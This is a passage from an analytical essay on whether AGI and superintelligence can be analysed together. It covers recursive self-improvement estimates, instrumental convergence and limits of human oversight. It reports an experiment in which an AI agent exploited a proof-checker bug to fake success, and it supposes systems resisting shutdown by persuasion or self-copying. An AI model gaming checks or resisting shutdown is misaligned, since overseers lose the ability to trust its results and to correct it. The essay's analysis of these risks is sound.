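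An explosion in the strict sense requires each improvement to take less time than the last. Suppose AI takes a year to double in capability, the improved AI takes six months to double again, the next doubling takes three months, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. They note the criticism that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, who published a paper against the singularity hypothesis in 2024. They add that such growth in nature usually slows long before it becomes infinite.

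This criticism is stronger against unlimited growth than against a quick passage to ASI. The year-10 machine needs fewer than seven doublings in planning to reach 100 times human speed. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, it would get there in just under two years, even if progress then stopped. Whether AGI and ASI can be analysed together therefore depends on whether AI research would speed up for a while, and by how much.

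Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out conditions for this. They dispute Good's word "unquestionably", because even fully automated research can slow down if ideas become harder to find or if some necessary input runs short. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computers for training. The answer depends on a loop with three links:

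1. Better algorithms make AI more capable.
2. More capable AI adds to the total research effort.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms.

For the first link, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning 1 per cent less computation for the same result, adds about 0.065 points. For the third link, they estimate that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if each 0.065-point gain increases research effort by at least 1 per cent, which is about 15 per cent for a full point.

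They have little direct evidence about the second link, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. More recently, engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent. At 9 per cent, an initial gain of 1 per cent in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.35 per cent, and so on. The gains keep shrinking and add up to about 2.4 per cent.

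The 9 per cent figure may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' figure very likely an overestimate, and a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Engineers' work is also only one part of research, which needs a lot of computation for experiments, so making engineers four times as productive increases the total research effort less than fourfold.

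But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Suppose the first ten points had made engineers only 30 per cent more productive. The last six would then account for a threefold increase, or about 21 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues do think that the effect of each additional point is growing. They cite a comparison of AI and human researchers' decisions about what to do next in a research project. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

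Present evidence therefore suggests that AI speeds up AI research but has not yet caused a self-sustaining acceleration. It does not show whether this will still be true once an AGI exists. In a study that METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and practised forecasters 8 per cent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. These forecasts do not contradict each other because they concern different events, and an AI able to build its successor might not build one that is much better.

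Even a real acceleration might not lead to ASI. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI makes one of them 100 times as fast. The total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, and further work on the improved process can save at most another half hour. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress a "growth spurt". It stops unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

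They also consider an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities. AI might keep improving at tasks where success is easy to check, such as programming, games and mathematics, including the tasks needed to improve its own algorithms. The loop could then continue without comparable progress in other work across the economy. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though such a system might also discover a more general method of learning. If it did not, automated research would widen the gap between the system's strongest and weakest abilities. The resulting machine, with a calculation speed of a billion and a planning speed of one, would not be an ASI.

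Genewein and colleagues describe several further obstacles and reasons why each might prove minor. For example, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But if the computing power available for AI grows tenfold a year, as they estimate, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. These researchers would still have to wait for experiments, because more thinking cannot speed up a chemical reaction that takes a week.

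A more speculative obstacle is that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but only on science from before Newton. They doubt it could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation. This isn't obviously a limit on machines in particular, since no person before Newton could have done it either, and people took centuries of observation and argument to develop the concepts. Many AGIs that could make observations and correct one another might do the same, but they would need time and laboratories.

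Politics could also slow progress. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chalmers discussed deliberate restraint in 2010. Competition between companies and between states, however, encourages faster progress.

After weighing these obstacles, Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that progress would stop exactly at human level. With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before AGI or to move fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. This gives some support for preparing for both AGI and ASI. But it does not show that the transition would take weeks rather than a decade, and "fairly smoothly" suggests a series of intermediate systems that people could study and might have to live with.

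### Equality by definition

Yampolskiy equates AGI with superintelligence without relying on a forecast. He takes three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom: one that works like a faster person, one that works like a large group of people, and one that can do what people cannot. He argues that an AGI, as he defines it, could be all three. On this view, the long debate about whether the "takeoff" to superintelligence would be fast or slow "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions."

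The definition of AGI does not affect how soon machines reach a given level of ability. Suppose that in 2030 a company builds a machine that equals people at every cognitive task, and that in 2040 it builds one that can efficiently learn anything that any agent can. Most writers would say that AGI arrived in 2030 and took about ten years to become ASI. On Yampolskiy's terms, the 2030 machine is only "human-level artificial intelligence", and AGI and superintelligence arrive together in 2040. People have the same ten years to prepare in both accounts. The debate about takeoff speed was about the length of this period, so on Yampolskiy's terms it becomes a debate about how long it takes to get from human-level AI to AGI.

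A universal learner would also need enough hardware to be superintelligent in all three forms. It would not work faster than a person if it ran on a slow computer, and a single copy would not be a large group.

Genewein and colleagues also draw their line between AGI and ASI by definition, and their choice of tens of thousands of experts is to some extent arbitrary. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because people can do more as their tools improve. If the experts could use any technology, they might build an ASI and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system an ASI once it does equally well with or without the help of a large group of people. By that standard, chess engines became superintelligent at chess at about the time human partners stopped improving their play. Both definitions allow for a period between AGI and ASI, so one can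 still investigate how long it would last.

### Which analyses can cover both

AGI and ASI can be analysed together when an argument assumes only a minimum level of ability that an AGI already meets, since an ASI meets it too. An argument that assumes a maximum, for example that experts can still follow the system's reasoning, may be sound for an AGI but fail for an ASI. The two must also be treated separately in any argument about the period between AGI and ASI.

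Arguments about limits carry over in the opposite direction, from ASI to AGI, because anything impossible for the more capable system is also impossible for the less capable one under the same conditions. Genewein and colleagues note that even an ASI could not play provably perfect chess, since this would require an exhaustive search through far too many positions. The same limit therefore applies to an AGI.

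The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, easily passes the test. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the same search that found the best moves will find the worst ones, so the program's skill does not determine whether it plays to win or to lose. The thesis sets no upper limit on intelligence, so one discussion can cover both AGI and ASI. An objection to it may still depend on the level of intelligence. Someone might argue that a mind far beyond ours would discover moral truths and be moved by them, while a human-level AGI could miss them as easily as people do.

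The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Genewein and colleagues, who trace the thesis to Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom, mention acquiring energy and computers, saving time, and avoiding being switched off. A system meant to cure a disease and one meant to win at chess would both achieve less if they were switched off. The reasoning requires a system that pursues goals and can see how its actions affect them, but it doesn't require superhuman ability. A sufficiently capable AGI would meet these conditions, and so might a system that fell short of AGI because it could not draw or understand music.

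Whether a system has agency matters more to this thesis than whether it is AGI or ASI. At either level, developers could try to build an "oracle", a system that answers questions without pursuing goals in the world. This would weaken the argument at both levels, though perhaps not remove it. Genewein and colleagues point out that an oracle trained to minimise its future prediction errors would have an incentive to make people more predictable.

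However, systems that share a tendency are not necessarily equally dangerous. Suppose an AGI and an ASI both have a reason to resist being switched off. The AGI might try to persuade the technician by email and fail, while the ASI might have copied itself elsewhere months before. The instrumental convergence thesis applies to both systems, but each one's chance of success also depends on its abilities, the number of copies and the safeguards around them.

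Analyses that assume people can check a system's work, such as plans to supervise AGI through expert review, cannot simply be extended to ASI. If an AGI drafts a contract about as well as a median lawyer, a good lawyer can find its mistakes. An ASI would, by definition, outperform large groups of lawyers, who might be unable to tell a brilliant clause from a harmful one.

People cannot necessarily check everything an AGI does, either. The year-10 AGI in the earlier example translates 64 times as fast as a person, so one human reviewer could check only a small fraction of its output. Other work, such as factoring a large number, is easy to check even if only an ASI could have done it, so whether people can check the work has to be judged task by task.

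Automatic checking can help with the volume, but a powerful system may find flaws in the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. This did not require superintelligence, and with an ASI, people might also fail to recognise a false success. It could also be hard to know when an AGI has become an ASI, because no established test yet measures *general* ability above the human level.

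AGI and ASI also differ in how they affect the balance of power between AI and human institutions. A single AGI at human speed is roughly comparable to one employee, and a tax office could treat it like any other employee or taxpayer. An ASI is by definition more capable than most of the organisations that might try to regulate it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress accelerated, even a small technical lead could give one company or government far greater capabilities than any other. Whether a million fast AGIs would upset the balance in a similar way depends on their price, their speed and how well they work together. An analysis of institutions has to state these figures, which the phrase "AGI or ASI" leaves out.

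An analysis that merges AGI and ASI into one stage cannot address questions about the period between them. Cunningham and colleagues list several drawbacks of faster change: workers have less time to find new jobs, laws and regulators fall behind, and developers have less time to put safeguards in place. Suppose a parliament needs two years to pass a law based on what it learns from the first AGI. In the four-ability example, if planning speed doubled every year, the law would take effect more than four years before ASI. If it doubled every month, ASI would arrive about 17 months before the law. The final system is equally capable in both cases, so an analysis of its capabilities alone would miss this difference.

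The proposal that people should use human-level AI to work out how to control more powerful systems also depends on a gap between AGI and ASI. It assumes that such AI can do useful safety research, that people can check the results, and that there is enough time to apply them before anyone builds an ASI. The proposal makes no sense if AGI and ASI are the same thing, but it may be a very good one if they are a decade apart.

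For employment, price can matter more than whether a system is AGI or ASI. An ASI that cost $10 billion a year might transform physics without replacing any hairdressers or clerks, while a cheap AGI could replace many clerks. AI Impacts recommends the "human cost" sense of human-level AI for questions about labour markets and economic growth, and the "any cost" sense for questions such as whether an AI would use illicit means to acquire resources. One expensive system could be enough to do that.

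Some analyses should begin before AGI. AI Impacts warns that predictions about a machine at least as good as people at everything may come true before such a machine exists. In the example, the year 7 machine would fail a strict definition of AGI because it plans at an eighth of human speed. But a company could pair it with one human planner and finish projects in 53 days that used to take a person 100, and the company might reduce its staff long before year 10.
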